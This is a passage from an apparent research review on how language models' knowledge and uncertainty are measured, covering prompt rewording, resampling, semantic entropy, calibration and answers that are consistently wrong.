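The researchers applied the methods to Mistral 7B, OLMo 2 7B and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used 1,000 test questions from MMLU, a collection of academic questions, and 1,000 from HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene. They set any thresholds on separate questions. Then they made small changes to the prompts that gave the model no new information about the test question: extra spaces, a typo in one word, shuffled answer options, or a solved example such as "What is 2+2?".

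Their main score for one method under two prompts combines two overlaps. One is the number of questions accepted under both prompts, divided by the number accepted under at least one. The other does the same for rejected questions. The score is their harmonic mean, which stays low if either overlap is low:

consistency = 2 × (acceptance overlap × rejection overlap) ÷ (acceptance overlap + rejection overlap)

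Shuffling the options produced a consistency of 40% for the token-probability method with Mistral 7B on MMLU. The reported figures fit a split, per 1,000 questions, of roughly 645 accepted both times, 100 rejected both times and 255 with changed verdicts, so about 75% of the verdicts stayed the same. Consistency is lower because it is the harmonic mean of two overlaps. Of the 900 questions accepted at least once, 645 (72%) were accepted both times, and of the 355 rejected at least once, 100 (28%) were rejected both times. The harmonic mean of 72% and 28% is 40%.

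If the method accepted about 77% of questions under each prompt but chose them independently, 65% of the verdicts would still match. The actual 75% is only moderately higher, so the low consistency score is a good reason to doubt that the method reliably identifies the same gaps twice.

Zhao and colleagues compared different methods on the same prompt by the raw share of matching verdicts. The lowest figure they highlight is 7%, for stated confidence against "none of the above" with Mistral 7B on HellaSwag. Stated confidence rejected 99.4% of the questions, while "none of the above" rejected 6.8%. Those rates alone force the share of matching verdicts to lie between 6.2% and 7.4%, whichever questions each method rejected. The 7% therefore reflects how often each method counts a question as known, and is almost no evidence of whether the methods rank questions alike. Both rejection rates were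 also poor guides to what the model knew, since it answered about 37% of the questions correctly.

Poor thresholds cause part of this problem. Some automatically chosen thresholds were as high as 0.98 or as low as 0.01. When Zhao and colleagues replaced such extreme values with 0.5, the consistency of stated confidence on HellaSwag after shuffling rose from 5% to 48%. On MMLU, where the two methods' rejection rates were closer (49.5% and 6.2%), 54% of their verdicts matched, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

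Adding a solved example to the prompt could also change the verdicts. The examples for the "more information" method ended with "No", meaning that no more information was needed. With one example in the prompt, Mistral 7B's requests for more information fell from 14% of MMLU questions to at most 1%, probably because the model copied the "No". Using larger models did not reliably make the methods more consistent.

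The usual overall score for these methods doesn't show this inconsistency. For the self-check with Mistral 7B on MMLU, consistency after shuffling was only 46%, but the overall score stayed at 0.50 across the small changes to the question because gains on some questions cancelled out losses on others.

### Fragile knowledge or different abilities

When a model's answers differ across question formats, one explanation is that its knowledge is fragile. Someone who firmly knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia can pick it from a list, say it unprompted and mention it correctly in an essay.

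In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence from 16 models that certain facts hold up better than others under many kinds of change. They measured how much a model's internal representation of a question moved when they changed the question's wording, format, context or language. Then, for questions the model had first answered correctly, they tested its accuracy on a kind of change they had left out of the measurement. For Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy was 83.8% on facts with stable representations and 66.3% on the others. However, stability may partly reflect how familiar a fact is, and it didn't always increase with a model's size or accuracy.

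The other explanation is that the formats test different abilities, such as recognition and recall, so a model can pass one and fail another without contradicting itself. Training experiments by Liu and colleagues support this explanation. When they trained GLM4-9B on questions in all four formats, the share of test questions it solved in all four rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. Extra training on multiple choice alone raised multiple-choice accuracy but left that share at 12.1%. Since the test questions were not in the training data, training on all four formats probably made the model better at handling the formats rather than teaching it the tested facts.

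Both explanations can be true of the same fact, if the model has stored it so weakly that only the easier formats bring it out. Their relative weight depends on what the tester changed. A difference in the abilities tested explains well why a model recognises an answer it can't recall, or loses track of a fact in a long text. It doesn't explain why an answer changes after a typo or when the options are reordered, because the task is still the same. In that case, either the model's answer or the method of judging it is fragile.

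Correct answers in every format are stronger evidence that a model knows a fact than correct answers to several wordings of one multiple-choice question, which all include the same helpful options. A failure in one format is only weak evidence that the model lacks the fact, especially if that format requires more of the model than the others.

### What a fair test should report

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, use the term *factual accessibility* instead of making a general claim about what a model knows. It means that the model gives an accepted answer to a specified question, after a specified conversation, with a specified model set-up and grading rule. Before their main tests, they also require the model to answer two different wordings of a question correctly. A claim of factual accessibility is narrower than "the model knows this", but other researchers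 can check it.

To make such a check possible, a report should give the exact wordings and explain how the researchers checked that they meant the same thing, as Faghih and colleagues did. It should also state the formats, the number of options, the score that guessing would produce, and the instructions, particularly whether the model could say "don't know". If a method uses a threshold, the report should state what it was, how the researchers chose it, and what share of questions it accepted. Without that share, readers could not see that the 7% figure was almost inevitable.

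Grading rules matter just as much. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) compared rankings of four open models across 12 prompt templates. The rankings had a correlation of 0.31 when simple text-matching rules graded the answers, but 0.92 when a language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. A ranking of four models is coarse, but the difference suggests that the grading method caused much of the apparent sensitivity to prompts.

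A grading rule can produce an agreement figure that is inconsistent with the model's accuracy. Zhao and colleagues report that only 25% of Llama 3.2 3B's answers on HellaSwag stayed the same after the options were shuffled, among questions that the token-probability method accepted both times. The model's average accuracy on those questions was 72%, so it must have chosen the right option both times on at least 43% of them. The 25% probably counts matching letters, such as B and B, although shuffling had moved the right answer to a different letter. Publishing the individual answers alongside the totals would let readers find and correct such errors.

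## Agreement as a predictor of correct answers

People who ask a model a question because they don't know the answer can't mark its reply as right or wrong, but they can check whether it gives the same answer when they reword the question. This check helps if right answers tend to match and wrong ones tend to differ. There is some reason to expect that they do, because two right answers to a question about Australia's capital must both be Canberra, while two wrong ones could name different cities.

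### The consistency hypothesis

Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this expectation into three statements about a model's answers to a question:

- *Sim-Correct:* a right answer is more similar to the other right answers than a wrong answer is to the right ones.
- *Sim-Separate:* right answers are more similar to one another than wrong answers are to one another.
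- *Sim-Any:* a right answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than a wrong answer is.

Each statement compares two averages. In the invented example below, a model answers the question about Australia's capital ten times, and the similarity of two answers is 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Each cell gives the average for right answers, then the average for wrong ones.

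| Statement | 6 Canberra, 3 Sydney, 1 Melbourne | 3 Canberra, 6 Sydney, 1 Melbourne |
|---|---|---|
| Sim-Correct | 1 against 0 (holds) | 1 against 0 (holds) |
| Sim-Separate | 1 against 0.50 (holds) | 1 against 0.71 (holds) |
| Sim-Any | 0.56 against 0.17 (holds) | 0.22 against 0.48 (fails) |

When Sydney is the most common answer, only Sim-Any fails, but it is also the only one of the three comparisons that can be used without knowing which answers are right. Sim-Correct can hardly fail when a question has a single right answer.

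Xiao and colleagues tested the statements on three datasets for question answering, two for summarisation, and three for turning requests into database queries. They used two models for each task, such as Granite 13B and Llama 2 70B for question answering, and drew 30 answers to each item at six levels of randomness. On average, all three statements held on every dataset with both models. The gap was largest for Sim-Correct. The evidence was weakest for summaries, probably because two good summaries can differ a lot.

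Some of this result follows from how answers were scored. For questions and summaries, an answer counted as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer, and answers that share words with the same reference often share words with each other.

An average over thousands of questions is also a poor guide to any one of them. The researchers therefore split each dataset into groups and ran a statistical test on each group. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Sim-Any needed groups of about five questions to pass in 60% of them. On Spider, a set of database requests, groups of about four were enough for it to pass in 80%. These results may be too favorable to Sim-Any, because the test treats every pair of answers as separate evidence even though each answer belongs to many pairs.

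Confidence scores based on Sim-Any were still useful. When Xiao and colleagues scored each answer by its average similarity to the other answers, the AUROC was 0.80 on trivia questions and 0.74–0.76 on Spider. Scoring by the average probability the model gave to the words of its answer reached 0.74 and 0.62, respectively. However, on two of the three database sets, Sim-Any held less strongly for a model with extra training on database queries. The researchers suggest that this training may have made the model's wrong answers less varied.

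### Semantic entropy

The usual reference method for turning resampled answers into a score is *semantic entropy*. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it to detect what they call confabulations: answers that are wrong and also arbitrary, so that asking again may produce a different one. For example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. The method has three steps:

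1. Resample the answer to a question. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as judged by a language model or a smaller program built for the purpose.
3. Find the share *p* of answers in each group and compute the entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

Suppose the ten answers about Australia are "Canberra" (three times), "It's Canberra" (twice), "The capital is Canberra" (once), "Sydney" (twice), "It's Sydney" (once) and "Melbourne" (once). Grouping them by meaning gives six answers for Canberra, three for Sydney and one for Melbourne, so the entropy is

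−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

The score would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and about 2.30 if they had ten different meanings. Without the second step, the example would have six groups instead of three and an entropy of 1.70. The model would then look much less certain than it is, just because it words its answers differently.

Counting answers like this is the simpler version of the method and works with any model. The full version also uses the probabilities the model gave to its answers, but the two performed about equally well.

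Farquhar and colleagues tested the full version on five sets of questions and six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which newer models have long overtaken. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, the full version predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping and 0.698 for a method that asked the model whether its own answer was true.

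The grouping step can also go wrong. When the researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave only the year, 1998, and others gave the exact date, 1 October 1998. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. The score is also the same for ten answers of Sydney as for ten of Canberra, and Farquhar and colleagues say it isn't suited to detecting such consistent errors.

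The ten answers used to calculate semantic entropy all come from one wording of the question. If a model always answers Berlin to one wording of the question about Germany's capital and always answers Hamburg to another, its semantic entropy is 0 for each wording. Pooling ten answers from each would raise the entropy to ln 2, or about 0.69, and reveal the conflict.

### Comparing rewording with resampling

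*Strength in Numbers* (Portillo Wightman, Delucia and Dredze, 2023) was an early study of agreement across prompts as a confidence score. It tested three models, T0, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3, on multiple-choice questions from ten datasets, using prompts written by people and by a language model. The agreement scores were better calibrated, meaning closer to the true chance of being right, than the probability a model gave to its answer under a single prompt. That comparison does not show whether resampling one prompt would have worked just as well.

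Wu and colleagues compared four scores on 16 models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three were agreement across resampled answers, agreement across rewordings, and stated confidence. The fourth, their own, compares 30 answers to the plain question with 30 answers to the same question after a short neutral sentence is added as context.

Apart from AUROC, they reported the *expected calibration error*, which measures how far a score is from the true chance of being right. The calculation sorts questions into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

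calibration error = Σ (share of questions in the bin) × |accuracy − average score|

Suppose a model has an agreement score of 0.9 on 60 questions and gets 75% of them right, and a score of 0.5 on another 40 and gets 25% right. The calibration error is the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the share of questions in each group, which here is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.19. A perfectly calibrated score has an error of 0.

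The table gives averages over the 16 models for SimpleQA Verified and for CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Score | SimpleQA, AUROC | SimpleQA, calibration error | CommonsenseQA, AUROC | CommonsenseQA, calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.792 | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.224 |
| Rewording | 0.773 | 0.411 | 0.634 | 0.271 |
| Stated confidence | 0.490 | 0.778 | 0.542 | 0.191 |
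| Added context | 0.823 | 0.166 | 0.722 | 0.189 |

Rewording scores slightly worse than resampling in these results, but the rewording figures are suspect, so they are poor evidence about which method works better. On SimpleQA, for each of the 16 models, the gap between the two methods is almost exactly the same on all four measures of quality. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, rewording is worse by 0.017 on each measure. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems, the AUROC for rewording is exactly 0.020 lower than for resampling with all 16 models. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce such a pattern.

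The evidence for added context is stronger, although the results behind the average varied by model. On SimpleQA, it had a higher AUROC than resampling for ten models, an equal one for one model, and a lower one for five, including GPT-4.1 and both Gemini models. The researchers also ran the comparison themselves, so they had more reason to tune their own method than its rivals.

The formula they give for added context has an odd feature. When answers either match or don't, it comes to roughly

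score = 1 − ½ Σ (p − q)²

where *p* and *q* are an answer's shares without and with the extra sentence. This measures whether the spread of answers changes, not whether the answers agree. A model that says Berlin half the time and Hamburg half the time, with or without the sentence, gets the top score of 1. So does one whose guesses scatter over hundreds of cities in both cases.

A simpler version avoids this problem by counting how often an answer given without the sentence matches one given with it. On SimpleQA, its AUROC was nearly as high, at 0.813, and its calibration error was slightly lower, at 0.155, so the method's success doesn't seem to depend on the formula.

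The extra sentence doesn't need to be on topic either. Wu and colleagues replaced their sentences with random text from the web and still got an AUROC of 0.801. Perhaps any small disturbance makes a model more likely to change an answer that it has no firm basis for. If so, rewording the question should do so too.

### Studies in which rewording did better

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, made a fairer comparison by keeping the number of answers fixed. They drew 12 answers either from one wording or from several, for example three from each of four wordings. They used 1,000 trivia questions and 1,000 search queries, and scored each question by how much its answers varied in meaning.

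| Model and questions | 12 answers from one wording | 2 answers from each of 6 wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, search queries | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, trivia | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, search queries | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 7B Base, trivia | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 7B Base, search queries | 0.778 | 0.779 |

For GPT-3.5 on trivia, the best split was three answers from each of four wordings, with an AUROC of 0.874. Six answers, one from each of six wordings, reached 0.849, slightly better than 12 answers from a single wording. The AUROC for semantic entropy also rose, from 0.801 with one wording to 0.831 with four.

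The Llama results suggest why. Llama 2 Base has only learned to predict text, while Llama 2 Chat was trained further to act as an assistant, partly from human ratings of its answers. Rewording made almost no difference to the base model's scores but clearly improved the chat model's. Cox and colleagues think the extra training makes a model's answers depend too much on the exact wording. A chat model may then give nearly the same answer every time to one wording, even if it would answer another differently.

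To examine this, they split the variation in answers into two parts:

total variation = average variation within each wording + variation between the wordings' averages

The second part made up a larger share of the total for the chat model than for the base model in every set-up, though often by only a few percentage points. This supports their explanation, but it comes from one pair of small models released in 2023. Like Wu and colleagues, Cox and colleagues were testing a method they had proposed.

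Nearly all current models are assistants with this kind of further training, so rewording may help them too. Ding found that GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 40 of 50 attempts on 77% of cases from GPQA Diamond. Repeating the same wording can do little to separate right answers from wrong ones when most agreement scores are this high.

Raising the randomness setting also makes answers more varied. Cox and colleagues found that this improved the AUROC but lowered accuracy. Rewording the question improved the AUROC without lowering accuracy. It also raised the AUROC more than adding irrelevant symbols to the question or changing the general instructions did.

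How well agreement predicts correct answers also depends on how the rewordings are generated. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), which also proposed the scoring method, reports higher AUROCs when the rewordings come from a procedure designed to make them more diverse, rather than from ordinary ChatGPT paraphrasing. This held on three datasets and with both models tested. Close paraphrases may change the wording too little to reveal conflicting answers.

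Paraphrases by a language model can also hide uncertainty. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) tested ways to detect ambiguous questions. Replacing simple mechanical changes to the questions with paraphrases by a language model lowered the AUROC from 0.708 to 0.637. Measured uncertainty was even lower with the paraphrases than with the unchanged question. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could mean the country or the American state. If the paraphrasing model writes "the country of Georgia" each time, every answer may be Tbilisi, and the score will not reflect the ambiguity. The study measured ambiguity rather than wrong answers, but the same process could make a model seem more certain of a fact than it is.

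Some researchers think that resampling and rewording measure different things. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) associates resampling mainly with *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness, and says that changing the prompt adds information about *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. But resampling can also reflect a lack of knowledge, because a model that lacks a fact may give different answers to the same wording. Rewording may also lead a model to answer wrongly about a fact it has stored, if the new wording is awkward.

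### Ranking, probability and knowledge

A score can rank answers well without giving the true chance that any of them is right. Cox and colleagues use the word "calibration" for AUROC, but AUROC measures only ranking. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though an answer that scored 0.9 would now score 0.45.

Confidence scores can also be well calibrated without separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model says it is 80% sure of every answer and gets 80% of them right, its calibration error is 0 but its AUROC is 0.5. Stated confidence came close to this on CommonsenseQA, where its calibration error was almost as low as that of added context but its AUROC was only 0.542. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 30 models on ten tasks, found that stated confidence can instead preserve a useful ranking without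 being calibrated.

Ranking well is of limited use when nearly all the answers are wrong. In Wu and colleagues' tests on SimpleQA, Gemma 3 4B with resampling had an AUROC of 0.785, meaning that right answers usually ranked above wrong ones. But its average precision, roughly the share of right answers among those ranked highest, was only 0.057. Right answers were so rare that even a highly ranked answer was probably wrong.

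For GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, Ding found a correlation of only 0.20 between agreement and whether the most common answer was right, with a calibration error of 0.41. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did better when it reasoned step by step, with a correlation of 0.38, a calibration error of 0.22, and wrong answers in 28% of cases with at least 80% agreement. The correlations were positive for every model and test Ding examined, but none was above 0.59.

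Calibration is easier to repair than ranking. If a tester finds that answers with 90% agreement are right 52% of the time, they can replace the score of 0.9 with 0.52. This correction requires questions with known answers, and it may fail on other kinds of questions or other models. In a small comparison with 50 GPQA questions, Ding averaged the rankings from three confidence scores for GPT-4.1-mini. The calibration error fell from 0.30 for agreement alone to 0.13 for the combined score, but the correlation with correctness stayed about the same (0.31 and 0.30). Averaged ranks centre on the middle of the scale, which reduces the calibration error for a model that gets about half of the questions right, so the lower error doesn't necessarily mean that the combined score is more informative.

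Even a score that ranks answers perfectly and gives their true probabilities wouldn't show that a model knows the facts. A model might guess people's native languages from their names, and be right 90% of the time for French-sounding names and 60% of the time for Italian-sounding ones. Confidence scores of 0.9 and 0.6 would then be perfectly calibrated and useful for deciding which answers to check, even if the model had learned nothing about any of the people. Agreement could also predict correct answers without such knowledge, if models guess more consistently on the kinds of questions where guesses tend to be right.

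## Answers that are stable and wrong

A stable error gets the same agreement score as a stable right answer, so the value of agreement as evidence depends on how common stable errors are and whether some other check can detect them.

### How common stable errors are

*Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) describes a test question about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B and its assistant version, Llama 3 8B Instruct, both chose the wrong antibiotic. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, Llama 3 8B's choice changed with the order, but the Instruct version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. An accuracy score would include one error for each model and would not show this difference.

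They tested 16 models from 2021 to 2024 on eight benchmarks with fixed answer options, varying the prompt for each question. They use the term *prompt multiplicity* for cases where different prompts lead to similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions, and they measure it in two ways:

- *Ambiguity* is the share of questions in a benchmark on which the model's answer changes at least once.
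- *Self-consistency* is the chance that two randomly chosen prompts get the same answer to a question.

An answer counts as stable if its self-consistency is at least 0.8. If nine of ten prompts produce the same answer and the tenth produces a different one, self-consistency is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which passes. An eight-to-two split gives 0.68, which fails. Each question goes into one of three groups: stable and right, stable and wrong, or unstable. The researchers call the unstable group "randomness". It includes questions where the answer to the standard prompt was correct, because another prompt could have produced a wrong one.

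For the four models in the table, most errors on TruthfulQA were stable, while many on Med-HALT, a set of medical exam questions, were not. The "same wrong answer" columns give minimums calculated from the other figures. OPT 30B, for example, was right 23% of the time on TruthfulQA and changed its answer on 23% of questions, so it must have given the same wrong answer to every prompt on at least 54%.

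| Model | TruthfulQA, right | Answer changed | Same wrong answer, at least | Med-HALT, right | Answer changed | Same wrong answer, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 39% | 17% | 44% | 35% | 31% | 34% |
| Llama 3 8B | 29% | 18% | 53% | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 22% | 45% | 35% | 61% | 5% |
| OPT 30B | 23% | 23% | 54% | 28% | 50% | 22% |

There is good reason to expect a contrast like this, since TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions, whereas several of the older models scored about 28% on Med-HALT, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. But the researchers also varied the prompts differently, shuffling six worked examples before the question on TruthfulQA and the answer options on Med-HALT. Answers may have changed more often on Med-HALT partly because small models are sensitive to the position of an option.

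Neither of these variations is a rewording. Of the study's three main benchmarks, only Wiki-FACTOR, which asks for the true continuation of a Wikipedia passage, used paraphrases. A program wrote ten for each question, and nobody checked that they kept the meaning. The models changed their answers on 37–48% of these questions, and their errors included both stable and unstable ones.

Some stable errors also reflect faults in the benchmarks. Med-HALT includes questions about images that the models never received. TruthfulQA marks Enrico Fermi as a wrong answer to a question about Nobel Prize winners in physics "from America", although Fermi became a US citizen.

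In *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, Hariprasad (2026) tested five small models on medical questions with the randomness turned off. Each question was asked in five prompt styles, including a formal one, a plain one, and one that told the model to answer as a physician taking an exam. On 77 of 200 questions from MedQA, which draws on the US medical licensing exam, the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option all five times. One of these questions described a woman whose chest pains woke her at night. The model chose propranolol every time, but the right answer was isosorbide dinitrate.

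Gemma 2 gave five matching answers to 127 of the 200 questions, but it was right on only 50 of those (39%). Its most common answer was right on 41% of the other 73 questions, so full agreement was not a sign of correctness for this model on this test.

In the published examples, however, the five styles changed only the instructions around the question. The question and the order of the options stayed the same, so a preference for a certain letter could also have produced matching answers.

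*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) presented models with the same clinical situation in superficially different forms, a test similar to rewording. It reports that, among models with similar scores on medical benchmarks, the more self-consistent ones repeated known medical mistakes more often. But within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict how prone the model was to mistakes on that topic. Consistency may therefore be useful for comparing models, but not for identifying which of a model's answers to distrust.

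### Errors that survive resampling

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied stable errors by resampling answers without rewording the questions. They drew 15 answers to each question a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the model's original answer. They tested nine models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA) questions.

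Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but about the same number of stable errors, or slightly more. Resampling therefore misses a greater share of a large model's mistakes. The stable errors may also fall on different questions, because a larger model may correct some of a smaller model's stable errors but repeat one wrong answer to questions where the smaller model's answers varied.

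An error can be stable under resampling and still disappear when someone rewords the question. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, describe a model that answered "No" each time they asked "Is 3691 a prime number?" It gave false factors, such as 7 and 13, as support. It correctly said yes when they asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, and it also got two other rewordings right. The evidence is limited because the right answer to every question in their set of prime numbers was "yes", so a model that tends to agree with whatever a reworded question suggests would have done just as well.

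There is some evidence that GPT-4.1's errors can persist across both repeated samples and different prompts. In Ding's study, 53 people wrote their own prompts and drew 50 answers to each of their assigned questions. For 28% of the GPQA questions given to GPT-4.1, everyone who tested the question found that at least 80% of the answers agreed and at most 30% were right. But an average of only 2.5 people tested each question under each condition, so many of these errors were checked with only two or three prompts.

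### Detecting stable errors

Many methods for detecting wrong answers rely on signs of uncertainty, which a stable error may not show. Ganesh and colleagues tested four scores of this kind. Two used the probabilities a model assigned to the answer options, one used its internal representations of the question and answer, and one used whether it labeled its own answer correct.

For each of the 16 models, Ganesh and colleagues compared a score's average for right answers with its average for wrong ones, and did the same for stable and unstable answers. They then tested whether the differences were more consistent across the models than chance would explain. Four scores and three benchmarks gave 12 tests of each kind. At the 5% level, stable and unstable answers differed in 11 of the 12 tests, but right and wrong answers differed in only six. On TruthfulQA, where most errors were stable, none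 of the four scores reliably separated right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers conclude that these methods detect consistency, not correctness. That claim is too general, because half of the tests found a difference in correctness. The test uses one average per model, so it can't show how well a score would sort individual answers, as AUROC would. A tiny difference would easily pass the test if it appeared in all 16 models. Several of the models are closely related, so they provide weaker evidence than 16 unrelated models would, and none is newer than Llama 3. The results may not apply to open-ended questions.

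Tan and colleagues measured AUROC for right answers against stable errors only, and then against an equal number of other errors. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ. The last two rows are for probes, which read a model's internal activity.

| Method | AUROC, stable errors | AUROC, other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.63 | 0.82 |
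| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe combined with a probe on a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition of a stable error, because the entropy is 0 when the resampled answers all mean the same thing. A right answer can at best tie that score, so the AUROC can't be much above 0.5. It ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across the four models and both sets of questions.

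The other rows are more informative, because the definition doesn't guarantee that those methods will fail. The probe also did worse on stable errors, which suggests that the model's internal activity during these errors is more like its activity during right answers. But an AUROC of 0.79 is well above chance, so the internal activity contained some information that the matching answers did not.

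Giving a model outside information can make its answers less consistent while improving some of them. Ganesh and colleagues describe a passage about a bar owner called Tarracino, for which Llama 3 8B Instruct usually chose a continuation that wrongly put his retirement in 1992. They then retrieved documents for each paraphrase of the passage. Only some paraphrases retrieved documents with the right year, 1989, and the model corrected itself in those cases. It was right more often, but its self-consistency fell from 0.82 to 0.45.

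### What causes stable errors

Tan and colleagues suggest that stable errors may come from common misconceptions in the training data or from biases that models pick up in later training, but they did not test either idea.

TruthfulQA offers some support for the first. One question asks who was the first person during the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger. Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently chose Rosa Parks, but Claudette Colvin had refused nine months before Parks did. Ganesh and colleagues searched the web for possible explanations of such errors and suggest that the model learned the more popular version of the story. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the answer and did not check the model's training data.

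Training data can also be out of date or contradict itself, and *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) lists both among the possible causes of false answers. The benchmark *HalluLens* (2025) also lists contradictory data, but it does not count an answer as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. By that definition, a model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data is wrong but not hallucinating. Researchers would have to change the data and retrain the model to find out how many stable errors come from bad data.

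Default answers are easier to test. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, rotated the options in multiple-choice questions given to 24 models. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern across questions was a preference for certain answer letters, regardless of which options they labeled. But without one model, Llama 3.2 1B, only a smaller effect remained. A letter preference could therefore explain many stable errors in a very weak model, but there is less reason to think it explains most of them in stronger ones.

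*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five models from the Mistral, Qwen and Llama families with the versions trained to be assistants, using 22,267 factual questions. It counted wrong answers whose words had an average probability of at least 0.95. The original models each gave between 38 and 104 such answers, and the assistant versions each gave between 560 and 2,061. When the assistant versions' answers to these questions were resampled ten times, they gave the same wrong answer every time in 68.4% of cases.

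They attribute most of the increase to changes in the models rather than to the chat format of the questions, but their figures suggest the opposite for two of the three pairs they tested. When they gave the assistant versions the same plain prompts as the original models, 51% of the increase remained for Mistral 7B, 34% for Qwen3 8B and only 15% for Llama 3 8B. The exact figures are uncertain, because they report two different counts for the assistant version of Qwen3 8B, 1,768 and 924, both apparently in chat format. Even so, with plain prompts every assistant version made at least four times as many confident errors as its original, so the training does seem to contribute.

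Huang and colleagues also report that the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.78 for the original models to 0.51 for the assistants. Other studies of assistant models, including one by Wu and colleagues, found much higher values for resampling, so 0.51 is probably not typical.

The confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. In most of these cases, the model probably had little information about the subject and learned to commit to an answer anyway. Popular misconceptions are unlikely to explain most of these errors, since few people hold any opinion about such subjects.

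Reasoning before answering can also make a model's errors more alike. Althoubi found this in all ten comparisons, which covered two Qwen3 models and five benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. When Althoubi looked only at questions that each model got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning, the effect remained in all nine comparisons that had enough questions. This check was needed because reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the remaining errors might have come from questions with a more tempting wrong answer. A fixed preference for certain option positions can't explain the effect either, because the model and the prompt stayed the same.

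The best-tested causes are therefore assistant training and reasoning. Both can make a model settle on one answer, but neither explains why it settles on a particular wrong answer. Misconceptions and bad data might explain that, but the evidence for them is mostly circumstantial.

### Confident errors when a model can answer correctly

A model that makes a confident error may still have the right answer. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for errors on questions to which the model "knows" the answer, meaning that its most likely answer and five resampled ones all match the correct answer exactly. All six answers are to the same wording, so the definition doesn't require the model to answer correctly when the question is reworded.

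The researchers then put one of two introductions before each question. In the first, a child asks for help with a big school project. The second, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, is about two students, Alice and Bob, who only need to pass a difficult test. The models, which had 7 to 27 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, now got some of the questions wrong. In between 10% and 40% of these errors, the model's confidence was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. With the child's introduction, the assistant version of Mistral 7B gave about a fifth of its wrong answers a probability of at least 0.9.

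Confident errors also tended to occur on the same questions in both settings. Simhi and colleagues divided the number of questions with a confident error in both settings by the number with one in either. For the same Mistral model on TriviaQA, this overlap was 36%, compared with 8% for errors chosen at random. They compared only which questions had confident errors, so the model may have given a different wrong answer in each setting.

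The introduction about Alice and Bob may cause mistakes, because it describes Alice as the smarter student and Bob, who answers the questions, as needing only half marks. A model that plays Bob convincingly should get some answers wrong. The child's request does not have this problem, but it also led to confident errors. A tester who saw only those answers might conclude that the model had never learned the facts, or had learned false ones, even though it had just answered the same questions correctly six times out of six.

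### Checking with a second model

If stable errors come from the quirks of one model's training, a different model may not share them. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen 2.5 14B made a stable error.

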